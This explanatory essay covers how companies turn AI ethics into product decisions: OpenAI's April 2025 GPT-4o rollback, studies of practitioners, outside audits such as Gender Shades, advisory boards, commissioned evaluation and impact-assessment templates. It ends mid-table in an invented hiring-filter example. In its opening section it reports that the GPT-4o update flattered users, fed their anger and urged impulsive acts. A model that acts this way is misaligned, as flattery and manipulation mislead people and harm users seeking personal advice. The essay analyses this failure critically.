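# How companies build ethics and human-impact analysis into AI development

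## From published principles to product decisions

Human-impact analysis means finding out, before and after an AI system's release, how it affects the people who use it or live with its results. The people affected by the results often outnumber the users. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, may have a few hundred users in personnel offices but rank hundreds of thousands of applicants. Companies usually group this work under "responsible AI" or "AI ethics". The responsible-AI staff who do it range from policy analysts to software engineers, and they seldom control the product. The product team, made up of engineers, designers and managers, builds the system and decides its features and release date. Human-impact analysis therefore matters in a company only if what the responsible-AI staff learn changes what the product team does.

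### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. Three days later, the company began restoring the old version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company came to release the update.

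The new version scored well on standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users liked it. Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking with the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

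Neither accuracy measurement nor security testing was likely to catch sycophancy. A team measuring accuracy checks whether answers are right, and a warm reply to someone about to quit a job in a temper may contain no false statements. Security testers look for what an attacker could do. The safety tests that could stop a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with "direct harms performed by a malicious user", but the users here were ordinary people getting answers they enjoyed. Someone doing human-impact analysis would have started by asking who comes to a chatbot for advice, in what state, and what a month of steady agreement does to them, or to the spouse or employer they are angry with. OpenAI did check how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but it had no release test for sycophancy. It conceded that it had not made the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus,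 though such use had grown a good deal within a year.

### Who decides what, stage by stage

Building an AI product begins with choosing a problem to solve. For a hiring tool, somebody has to define a good candidate, and a definition based on past hires carries over past managers' preferences. Product managers and executives usually make these decisions, often with the customer. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They report that teams in the early studies often ignored fairness at this stage, and that more teams in studies from 2024 and 2025 raised it.

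The next step is preparing the data. Data scientists typically write the labelling instructions, which specify, for example, which comments count as abusive. The people who apply the labels mostly work for outside vendors. According to Deng and colleagues, they have few ways to tell anyone when they notice that an instruction introduces a bias.

In training, engineers and researchers decide what to reward. At OpenAI the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update the engineers added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, it seems to have weakened the main signal that had held flattery in check. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough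 nuance" when it used this feedback. The relative weight of two reward signals changed how ChatGPT treated people in distress, although it looks like a purely technical setting.

Research and safety teams tend to decide which evaluations can stop a release and which are only used to track progress, and outsiders rarely see that decision. OpenAI had tests for deception and for hallucination (confident invention of facts), but used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

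Then managers decide whether to ship. At OpenAI the choice lay between good numbers and a few testers' unease, and the numbers won.

After a release, the product team usually decides how bad things must get before anyone acts, with help from whoever reads the complaints. OpenAI watched for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and started the full reversal on Monday. At other companies, user reports arrive through customer service or through trust-and-safety teams, which handle abuse on a platform. Deng and colleagues found studies of firms that now log such incidents in internal databases.

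Most responsible-AI work happens late in this cycle. Most of the available tools evaluate a finished model's output, and companies tend to consult users after the core features are fixed. The cycle also often involves several companies. A firm that builds an app on another company's model cannot see how the model's developer chose the data or the rewards, while the developer may know little about the app's users. Deng and colleagues borrow the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which nobody can see who made which decisions.

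### Principles, then suspicion, then job titles

Corporate AI ethics grew out of a collapse in trust in technology companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study of people who do this work, dates the collapse to around 2018, the year the Financial Times summed up with the word "techlash". The Cambridge Analytica affair had shown how a political consultancy could exploit Facebook users' data, and Congress was calling executives to testify. Companies responded by publishing principles, usually a mix of fairness, transparency and accountability. They also hired social scientists and engineers to develop ethics in house, and released free software for testing models for bias.

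Critics soon called this "ethics washing". Some thought the principles were unenforceable and too vague to rule anything out. Others thought companies were using ethics to protect their reputations and in-house researchers to tame the debate. A more basic objection was that companies had taken for granted that the systems would be built.

In June 2022 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, asked its directors how they ran their ethics teams. *Supporting Corporate Responsibilities with Emerging AI Technologies* summarises the session and mentions "possible gaps between endorsing AI ethics and fully operationalizing AI ethics". One company had chosen a firm-wide review process over a single ethics team, with each review ending in a decision on whether to go ahead.

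Since about 2023, companies have created formal roles for this work. Deng and colleagues list studies of responsible-AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, along with steering committees and mandatory checklists. These roles can be insecure. Kanchwala (2026) wrote in *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* that the person reported to be OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist had left within a year and that no successor had been named.

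### Decoupling

Accusing a company of ethics washing implies bad faith, but sociologists have an older explanation that doesn't. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that schools, hospitals and firms keep many offices and procedures that contribute little to the work itself because the outside world expects them. A safety department, for example, makes a firm look competent and lawful, while a firm without one looks negligent and may pay higher insurance premiums or legal costs.

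Such structures would disrupt daily business if managers enforced them strictly, so organisations let their work depart from the formal structure. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling. Managers keep the goals vague, inspect lightly and avoid gathering figures that would show whether the structure achieves anything. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore cure rates. Decoupling can persist among sincere people, because staff who believe in the structure work around its gaps informally to keep things running.

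*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* borrows a distinction between two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, a company promises fairness reviews but never holds them, while in means–ends decoupling, it holds every review but ships exactly what it would have shipped anyway. The study argues that AI ethics is especially prone to means–ends decoupling because its results are hard to measure and its advocates inside the company are promoting a cause that came from outside. The study's 25 interviews, 21 of them with people on the ethics side, are consistent with this argument. Interviewees described colleagues who warmly supported their aims and leaders who gave them too little authority or money to pursue those aims. The sample is small, though. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

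The GPT-4o episode looks more like policy–practice decoupling. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company was also researching emotional reliance, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in this model. But OpenAI had not made any of this into a test that a new version had to pass, which could happen even if everyone involved was sincere.

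It is hard to establish from outside how common the gap is across the industry, because surveys can count only what companies disclose. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* covers 200 large technology companies. Of these, 77 had public AI principles, 24 explained how they govern AI internally, and none showed proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies from every sector, most of them users of AI rather than specialist developers. Of these, 43.7% publicly communicate an AI strategy, and 72% do not report any impact assessment of AI.

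The figures in the larger survey come mainly from a language model that extracted only explicit statements from company documents. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. A firm with a thorough but private practice would therefore score as badly as a firm with none. Companies have a reason to advertise good practice, so some of those that report none probably have none. But they also have a legal reason not to disclose a list of harms they foresaw.

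### What 161 studies of practitioners found

Better evidence comes from people who work inside companies, and Deng and colleagues have collected more of it than anyone else. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched four computer-science databases by keyword, and ran targeted searches in broader databases such as PubMed and Web of Science. They then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed papers that studied people who work on AI in industry through interviews, surveys, workshops or observation. They excluded papers that only proposed a tool and studies solely of academics or public-sector developers. This left 161 papers published between 2019 and August 2025. The team read them all without help from generative AI and grouped the findings by theme.

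Much has improved since the papers from 2019 to 2022, in which many developers did not regard fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Some discovered bias "by happenstance", and some were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harm. Many had never heard of the free testing toolkits. Papers since 2023 describe in-house testing routines, staff who adapt the toolkits to their own products, and documentation duties that count towards some employees' performance targets. Most of this comparison is between different groups of interviewees, so part of the change could come from who took part. One study, Vaast (2025), avoids this problem because it went back in 2023 to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020. They saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

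More than 120 of the 161 papers say that companies give ethics work lower priority than other AI development, and this complaint appears in papers from 2019 through 2025. The work gets too few staff, and fairness checks are squeezed into the product team's timetable. Leaders push back when a finding would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said they had time only for superficial bias checks, and some feared that the work was becoming box-ticking. Start-ups do worse than large companies because staying in business leaves them little capacity for anything else.

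These findings are compatible, because awareness, job titles and tools can all grow while the order of priorities stays the same. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict roughly this, since a company can add a structure far more easily than it can hand over authority. But priority may not be the only problem. Deng and colleagues give the same round figure, more than 120 papers, for a lack of expertise among the people doing the work, and count over 100 papers that find the available tools and guidelines too general to use.

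The figure of 120 counts papers that mention the problem, not companies, and it doesn't measure how severe the problem was or whether it eased over time. The evidence is largely testimony, since 106 of the papers used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. The participants are mostly Western, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues give the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

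The largest gap in the research concerns generative AI, which produces text and images. Most of the studies cover older predictive systems, which score or classify, and Deng and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study. The public learns about decisions inside these companies largely from the companies' own accounts, such as OpenAI's on sycophancy, and from journalists and former staff.

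Universities, charities and public bodies publish a lot of research on how AI systems affect people, and a company could in principle rely on it instead of doing its own. Is that enough? If not, which internal mechanisms would work? The candidates are a written assessment of whom a system may harm, a required approval during development, a measure that must not get worse, a named person accountable for the outcome, different promotion criteria, and a legal duty.

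## What outside research can and cannot do for a company

A company that relied on outside research would save the cost of doing its own, and the public might trust the findings more. Whether this could work depends partly on the kind of outside research. The four main kinds are independent studies, academic work that companies fund, advisory boards, and commissioned evaluation, meaning outside testing that a company arranges on terms it has agreed to.

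### Who asks, who sees, who publishes, who acts

An independent study comes from a university, charity, newsroom or public body that has no contract with the company. The researchers choose the question and may publish whatever they find. They usually see only what a customer could, such as the system's responses to test inputs. The company does not have to act on the result unless a law or court requires it to. In 2016, for example, ProPublica journalists analysed a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and showed that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

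When a company funds academic work, it typically sets a theme and picks the winning proposals, and the academics choose their question within those limits. The grant agreement specifies whether they get company data and whether the company may read the manuscript before publication. They can normally publish their findings, though they may be hoping for another grant. The company does not have to use what they learn.

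Executives choose the members of an advisory board and usually its agenda. The members see what the executives show them, often under a confidentiality agreement that limits what they can publish, and the company may ignore their advice.

In a commissioned evaluation, the company and the researchers first negotiate the research question, the researchers' access and their right to publish. Two academics, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, worked on such terms for pymetrics, a firm that screens job candidates. They examined its code and tested its software on deliberately biased data, which they could hardly have done without a contract. But the company still decides what to change afterwards.

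### The case for relying on outsiders

Employees who find something embarrassing generally need their employer's permission to publish it. The best-known example is Google's 2020 dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team. She had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. The paper was about the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use and the prejudices in their training data. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would discuss a leaving date if Google didn't tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

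Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, wrote that the paper ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient, and that Gebru had submitted it too late for proper review. Whatever the merits of those objections, Google had power only over its own employees, not over Bender. The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru's and Bender's names but without those of some Google co-authors. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had told researchers not to portray its technology negatively in at least three papers.

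Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing, 56 of whom had worked on an audit, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Half of the auditors with no tie to the company said they always published their results, while 30% of in-house and contracted auditors said they published half the time or less. Publishing results can create public pressure, and 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems only under such pressure. Independent researchers also don't need permission from company lawyers, who several interviewees said would rather not know about problems. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, said that lawyers block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability around harm".

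Outsiders also know things that no single company can. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, they will include people with most illnesses, occupations and family problems, and its developer can't employ a specialist in each. Deng and colleagues found that companies have begun to consult domain experts and end users, although the practitioners in their studies often struggle to do so meaningfully.

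Outside researchers don't work for the company they study, but they still face risks, which weakens the third argument, that they have no career at stake. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of Congress that she had met "corporate hostility" for publishing evidence of bias in a commercial product. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and her co-authors that the biggest barrier was probably legal. Automated data collection often breaches a website's terms of service, and American prosecutors could treat that as computer crime. A federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that research into algorithmic discrimination does not break computer crime law, but the journalist still worried because courts disagree.

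### What happened after Gender Shades

The best evidence that outsiders can change a product comes from facial analysis. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types. In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through software that labels faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. Each product labeled between 87.9% and 93.7% of the faces correctly overall, but accuracy differed widely between groups. Microsoft's software mislabeled 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. IBM's mislabeled 34.7% and 0.3% of these groups, respectively.

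To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose images were as sharp as the European ones and whose parliament had the widest range of skin types. All three products still did worst on darker-skinned women.

They sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names left out, and published it with the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

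| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three audited companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the paper, and IBM did so after 66 days. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs, so the audit very probably caused at least part of the change. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had measured their products in 2017 and so nobody knows whether they improved more slowly. Over all faces, both did better in 2018 than IBM and Face++ had done a year earlier.

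Conditions for this audit were also unusually good. Any customer could buy the product and test it, each photograph had an agreed label, and the audit named three rivals at once, so a company that did nothing would look worse than its competitors. Fixing the products also made them more accurate overall, so the companies gave up little commercial value by making them fairer.

The follow-up also shows why a company's own figures may need checking. When IBM replicated the test on the new version of its software, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

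When outside researchers find a flaw in a product, the company may fix only what they tested. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products had their smallest disparities when guessing a person's sex, the task on which outsiders had publicly audited them. Matching a photograph to a person's identity is a different task, and errors in it are arguably more dangerous. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

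### Too late, too little access, no authority

Buolamwini and Gebru tested facial analysis software that was already on sale. Much of what determines a system's effects happens before release, in versions and data that outsiders never see. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and her co-authors, all in-house auditors had the technical access and data they needed, but 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of independent ones did not. Overall, 42% of auditors could not get reports of harm collected after release.

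The earliest evidence about OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 was in the company's own A/B test and its testers' comments, and an independent psychologist had access to neither. By the time a psychologist could have designed a study, recruited participants and found a journal to publish it, OpenAI would have withdrawn the model and trained several others.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggests that a company can't count on existing research to warn it of problems in advance. In its sample of papers on generative AI, only 6% of academic papers and 4% of corporate ones dealt with high-risk areas of use. Sixteen academic papers and six corporate ones addressed behavioural topics, but none of them covered addiction or the risk of forming a relationship with a chatbot. A product team worried about flattery would have found almost nothing on it in the sample.

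Good findings may not translate into a design choice. If psychologists establish that heavy chatbot users grow lonelier, an engineer still has to decide whether to change the reward signal, the memory feature or the notifications, and the study may give no reason to prefer one of them. An internal audit lead at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and her co-authors that sessions with affected people produced goodwill and sticky notes, but added, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code." Buolamwini and Gebru avoided this problem by reporting error rates, which engineers already work to reduce, but companies still chose the remedy. IBM built a more varied training set from Flickr photographs whose subjects had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

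Auditors may also lack the authority to get changes made. Of those surveyed, 80% said a company had not made changes they recommended to an AI system. This figure covers in-house and contracted auditors as well as independent ones, so it can't show that outsiders do worse, though writers often quote it against outside auditing. One rejected recommendation is enough to put an auditor in that group, so the figure also doesn't mean that companies ignored 80% of recommendations. The answers about unmet needs are more informative. Among the 43 auditors who answered, 65% could not get a commitment to fix the problems they found within a set time, and 53% lacked the power to require changes before release. The sample is small and mostly American, but it suggests that working inside a company gives auditors access without necessarily giving them the authority to require changes.

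### Does a company need knowledge to use knowledge?

There is also an argument from economics that outside research cannot replace internal work, even in principle. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to recognize which outside findings matter, understand them and use them. They called the ability to do this absorptive capacity. On this view, a research department both makes discoveries and trains people who can use discoveries made elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal's data on American manufacturers broadly fitted the idea, with firms tending to spend more on research where outside knowledge was harder to learn from.

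Two other parts of the theory apply to ethics staff. Cohen and Levinthal thought that having a single expert read the outside literature is not enough, because colleagues who share none of the expert's background cannot understand what the expert tells them. They also thought that a firm's capacity to absorb outside research depends on what it has already learned. A firm that neglects a field early may later be unable to tell what it is missing, and so see no reason to start.

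Ahmed and colleagues (2024) offer a partial test in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*. They looked at which research the holders of AI patents cite, assuming that a citation indicates knowledge moving into technology. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, they found that AI patents had cited 17 academic papers on responsible AI and three from industry. The companies that published the most responsible-AI research also cited the most of it, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict. But companies that publish a lot also tend to be large and to file many patents, which could produce the same pattern.

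Patents are a poor measure of whether companies use ethics research. A team might drop a feature, rewrite its labelling instructions or delay a launch because of a study, and none of those decisions would produce a patent. The tiny counts show that this research rarely feeds into inventions, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it influences decisions.

Two product cases fit the theory poorly, in opposite ways. Face++ had the weakest public response of the three audited companies, at least in the English-language sources that Raji and Buolamwini could search, yet it cut its error rate on darker-skinned women by 30 percentage points, more than either of the others. Ordinary machine learning skill was probably enough, since the finding was expressed in terms its engineers already used. At OpenAI in April 2025, staff already knew of the risk, but the company still released the update.

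*Absorptive Capacity: A Review, Reconceptualization, and Extension* (Zahra and George, 2002) distinguishes a firm's potential capacity, its ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, from its realised capacity, its ability to transform and exploit that knowledge. The distinction fits OpenAI well. Hiring psychologists would raise its potential capacity but might do nothing for its realised capacity. So absorptive capacity looks necessary when a finding concerns people's psychology or social lives, and less so when the finding is an error rate, but it doesn't give a company a reason to act on what it has understood.

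### Money and hand-picked advisers

If outsiders are valuable because they are independent, it matters who pays them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Among computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, they found that more than half of the AI ethics researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They argue that this money can have an effect without changing any professor's opinion, because a company can look for academics who already hold convenient views and help them do more work than their critics.

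The objection is that a grant does not prove that a finding is biased. Historians of tobacco had the industry's internal papers, which lawsuits forced into the open, but Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable archive for technology companies. Many academics also take company money and still criticise the donor. Even so, a company that wants honest warnings has reason to worry about bias, because if it has paid only for research that reassures it, it will be misled along with everyone else who relies on that research.

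Advisory boards have had a mixed record. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, which planned to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another appointee declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met. The dispute was about whom Google picked, so it didn't show whether the council's advice would have changed a product.

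Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its AI ethics board's advice in 2019 not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022, most of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers, but Axon announced plans for such drones after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and the company paused the project. A board of this kind can persuade a company that is willing to listen. If the company isn't willing, members can resign publicly, but that is unlikely to work more than once.

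OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, six months after the sycophantic update. Its eight members include specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human–computer interaction, whose expertise a team of machine-learning engineers probably lacks. They advise the company, which said it remained responsible for its decisions. Such a council might well have recognised the danger of the April update if someone had shown it the model in time, but it could not have delayed the launch.

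### Testing on agreed terms

Commissioned evaluation is meant to solve the problem of access, and in the autumn of 2026 it became the remedy that both companies and governments favoured. On September 29, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

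*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes an accord with four steps. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", to partner with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

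An audit of controls tests whether a company's safeguards work as intended, which is narrower than studying how its products affect people. An auditor might find no problems with a company's controls against hackers and people trying to make weapons, even if the company never measures whether users become dependent on its chatbot.

Six countries and ten companies signed a second voluntary text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9, 2026. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The text promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026).

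Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law for the most advanced developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. The evaluators could see a model while its developers are still shaping it. The government's power to block training would also put part of the decision outside the company, which neither voluntary text does. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favour.

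The standing objection to commissioned evaluation is that the company can choose a friendly evaluator, ask a narrow question, allow too little time and withhold the report. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear precedent in other industries for auditors whose judgement suffered because the audited firm selected, paid or employed them. The standard example in AI is HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. It hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product, then released the report only under a non-disclosure agreement. Critics said it had also misrepresented the results.

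Defenders reasonably reply that without an agreement, outsiders usually have nothing to inspect before release, and that an imperfect test may be worth more than none. They can also point out that terms vary. pymetrics, for example, published the method and results of its audit in full. Other researchers' complaint, made in an open letter, was that pymetrics marketed the study as a "third-party audit" although the company had funded it and several employees were co-authors. Evaluators may also stay honest to protect their reputations. When Costanza-Chock and her co-authors asked respondents to name the best auditors in the field, everyone named more than once had published at least one audit.

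The law can also keep managers from choosing their own auditors, as it does in finance. Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of the board, rather than management, has hired the financial auditor of each listed American company. The board committees in the White House accord are similar. However, financial auditors work to accounting standards that took decades to settle, while only 7% of AI auditors in the 2022 survey used a standardised framework.

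These replies show that commissioned evaluation can be useful, but it still isn't independent. The best quick test of how much to trust it is whether the evaluator has the right to publish. Evaluators also rely on company staff to speak frankly. Staff may be more careful after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, in a dispute that involved contact with the evaluator METR.

### Dividing the work

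People inside and outside Twitter worked together to address bias in its image cropping tool. The company used AI to choose which part of a photograph appeared in a preview, and users noticed that the tool seemed to favor white faces. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that independent researchers and Twitter's in-house team both confirmed the bias, and that the company stopped using the tool for most previews. Twitter also released the code in 2021 and paid prizes to outsiders who could demonstrate further harms. Users had spotted a problem the company had missed, but only staff could remove the tool from the product.

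A company needs its own research even when outside research is good, because somebody with access has to apply a finding to a particular product before release, and somebody with authority has to accept the downsides of acting on it. It also needs outside research, because otherwise it would decide alone what to measure, what counts as an error and what the public hears.

| | Task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
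| **Outsiders do better** | Comparing rival products on one test | They can name every company and have no product of their own to protect |
| | Publishing embarrassing findings | They don't need the company's permission |
| | Asking whether a product should exist | Their jobs don't depend on its launch |
| **Only insiders can do** | Choosing features, training data and reward signals | These choices happen daily, in versions that nobody else has |
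| | Turning a finding into a design change | It takes detailed knowledge of how the product works |
| | Delaying a release, where no law gives a regulator that power | Managers hold the decision |
| **Needs both** | Testing a model before release | The company grants access, and outsiders supply independence |
| | Studying effects on users over months | The company has the usage data, and outsiders often have the clinical or social expertise |
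| | Checking that a repair worked | The company makes the repair, and outsiders measure it by a standard the company did not choose |

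## Impact assessments: working out who may be harmed and how

People inside a company have to apply outside findings to its particular product, and they often start with an impact assessment, a structured document that lists whom a system may affect, how and how badly, and what the team will do about it. The method comes from environmental law. Since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, American federal agencies have had to study the effects of major projects before going ahead, and governments later adapted the idea to privacy, policing and human rights. By 2021 there were at least 38 methods for assessing the impact of AI. The EU's AI Act will require some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess those systems' effects on fundamental rights.

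Three published documents show what an impact assessment contains. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is the public version of a form that the company requires for all its AI systems under its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. *AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives guidance for organisations of any size. The *Responsible Technology Review Template* (2025), from the workplace software company Atlassian, is the most informal of the three.

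### From uses to a revision date

An assessment starts from uses, because the same feature can have very different effects depending on who uses it. Microsoft defines an intended use by who uses the system, for what purpose and where. Under Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022), a team lists every use it can think of, "no matter how outlandish they seem at first". It then sorts them into uses it designs and tests for, foreseeable uses it doesn't support, and misuse. The guide's running example is a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. Allocating beds is an intended use, but an insurer might also use the system to refuse to pay for any stay longer than predicted. A team could easily miss this if it thought only about its customer, the hospital.

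Teams then identify the people who may be affected. Microsoft gives them ten prompts and asks for at least one group under each. The prompts cover users, operators and attackers, as well as relatives, bystanders and whole communities. Microsoft counts patients as direct stakeholders in the hospital system, even though they never use it, because it makes predictions about them. The guide separates emergency patients from scheduled surgery patients because the model has less medical history for some emergency patients and will probably predict their length of stay less accurately. Atlassian also asks about people who don't use the product themselves, such as job candidates.

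The team then lists the possible benefits and harms for each group, which reveals harms it would miss by looking only at the average. In the hospital example, patients on low incomes may have left early in the past because they couldn't afford to stay. A model trained on those records would predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill, and they could be denied a bed as a result. Microsoft also asks how each group would be affected if the system made a predictable mistake, such as a false alarm or a missed case, or if someone misused it. Atlassian suggests thinking about how "a supervillain" might abuse the technology.

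A team can't work on every harm at once, so it has to rank them. A common method from risk management is to score each harm from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 5 for likelihood, then multiply the two. The product is less exact than it looks, because the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. It also gives a nuisance that is certain to happen (1 × 5) the same score as an unlikely death (5 × 1). The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights at least break severity into how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can put it right.

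Microsoft's form uses three triggers rather than scores for severity or likelihood: an effect on someone's legal position or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. If a use or misuse could meet any of them, the team must report it to a central Office of Responsible AI. This means a team can't avoid reporting a grave harm by calling it unlikely, but the triggers don't help anyone decide which harms to deal with first.

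The last steps cover how to mitigate harms, what risk remains, who is responsible and when to revise the assessment. Microsoft's teams match each harm to a requirement in the company's Standard where possible and otherwise think of their own remedy. The three documents differ most in these steps and in their timing.

| | Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42005 | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Early, when the team defines the product's vision and requirements | A clause on timing | Preferably before development, but this is optional |
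| **Rating** | Three triggers, no score | Clause on setting thresholds and impact scales | Red, yellow or green, chosen by the team |
| **Remaining risk** | Team discusses unmitigated harms, but the form has no field for the result | No heading of its own | No field |
| **Responsibility** | Named reviewers, and at minimum a product manager who checks that the form is complete | Clauses on allocating responsibilities and on approval | Project lead takes part throughout |
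| **Revision** | At least yearly, for each new intended use and before each new release stage | A clause on monitoring and review | When the project changes direction, users or release stage |

Microsoft's table of harms has no column for the risk that remains after mitigation. This is a weakness because whoever approves a system accepts that risk, and a list of planned mitigations doesn't tell them how large it is. The table also has no columns for who will carry out each mitigation or by when. A company that adopted the form could easily add all three.

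### An invented example: a hiring filter

In this invented example, a retailer wants software to read job applications and pass the most promising ones to its recruiters. Before release, the team tests the software on 10,000 past applicants from each of two groups. It passes 3,000 people from group A (30%) and 2,100 from group B (21%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.70.

American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such cases in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The filter falls short of that benchmark, and 900 fewer people from group B advance. A useful form would contain something like this:

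| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Intended use** | Recruiters at head office use the filter to choose which applications to read |
| **Other foreseeable uses** | Recruiters treat a rejection as final; managers borrow the scores to decide promotions |
| **People affected** | Applicants, who never see the filter; their dependants; recruiters; store managers |
| **Benefit** | Recruiters read 5,100 applications instead of 20,000, and applicants hear back sooner |
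| **Harm** | Suitable people in group B lose the chance of a job |
| **Severity** | High: they lose possible income, and those rejected don't know why and can't appeal |
| **Likelihood** | Gap already observed in testing; share of rejected applicants who could do the job still unknown |
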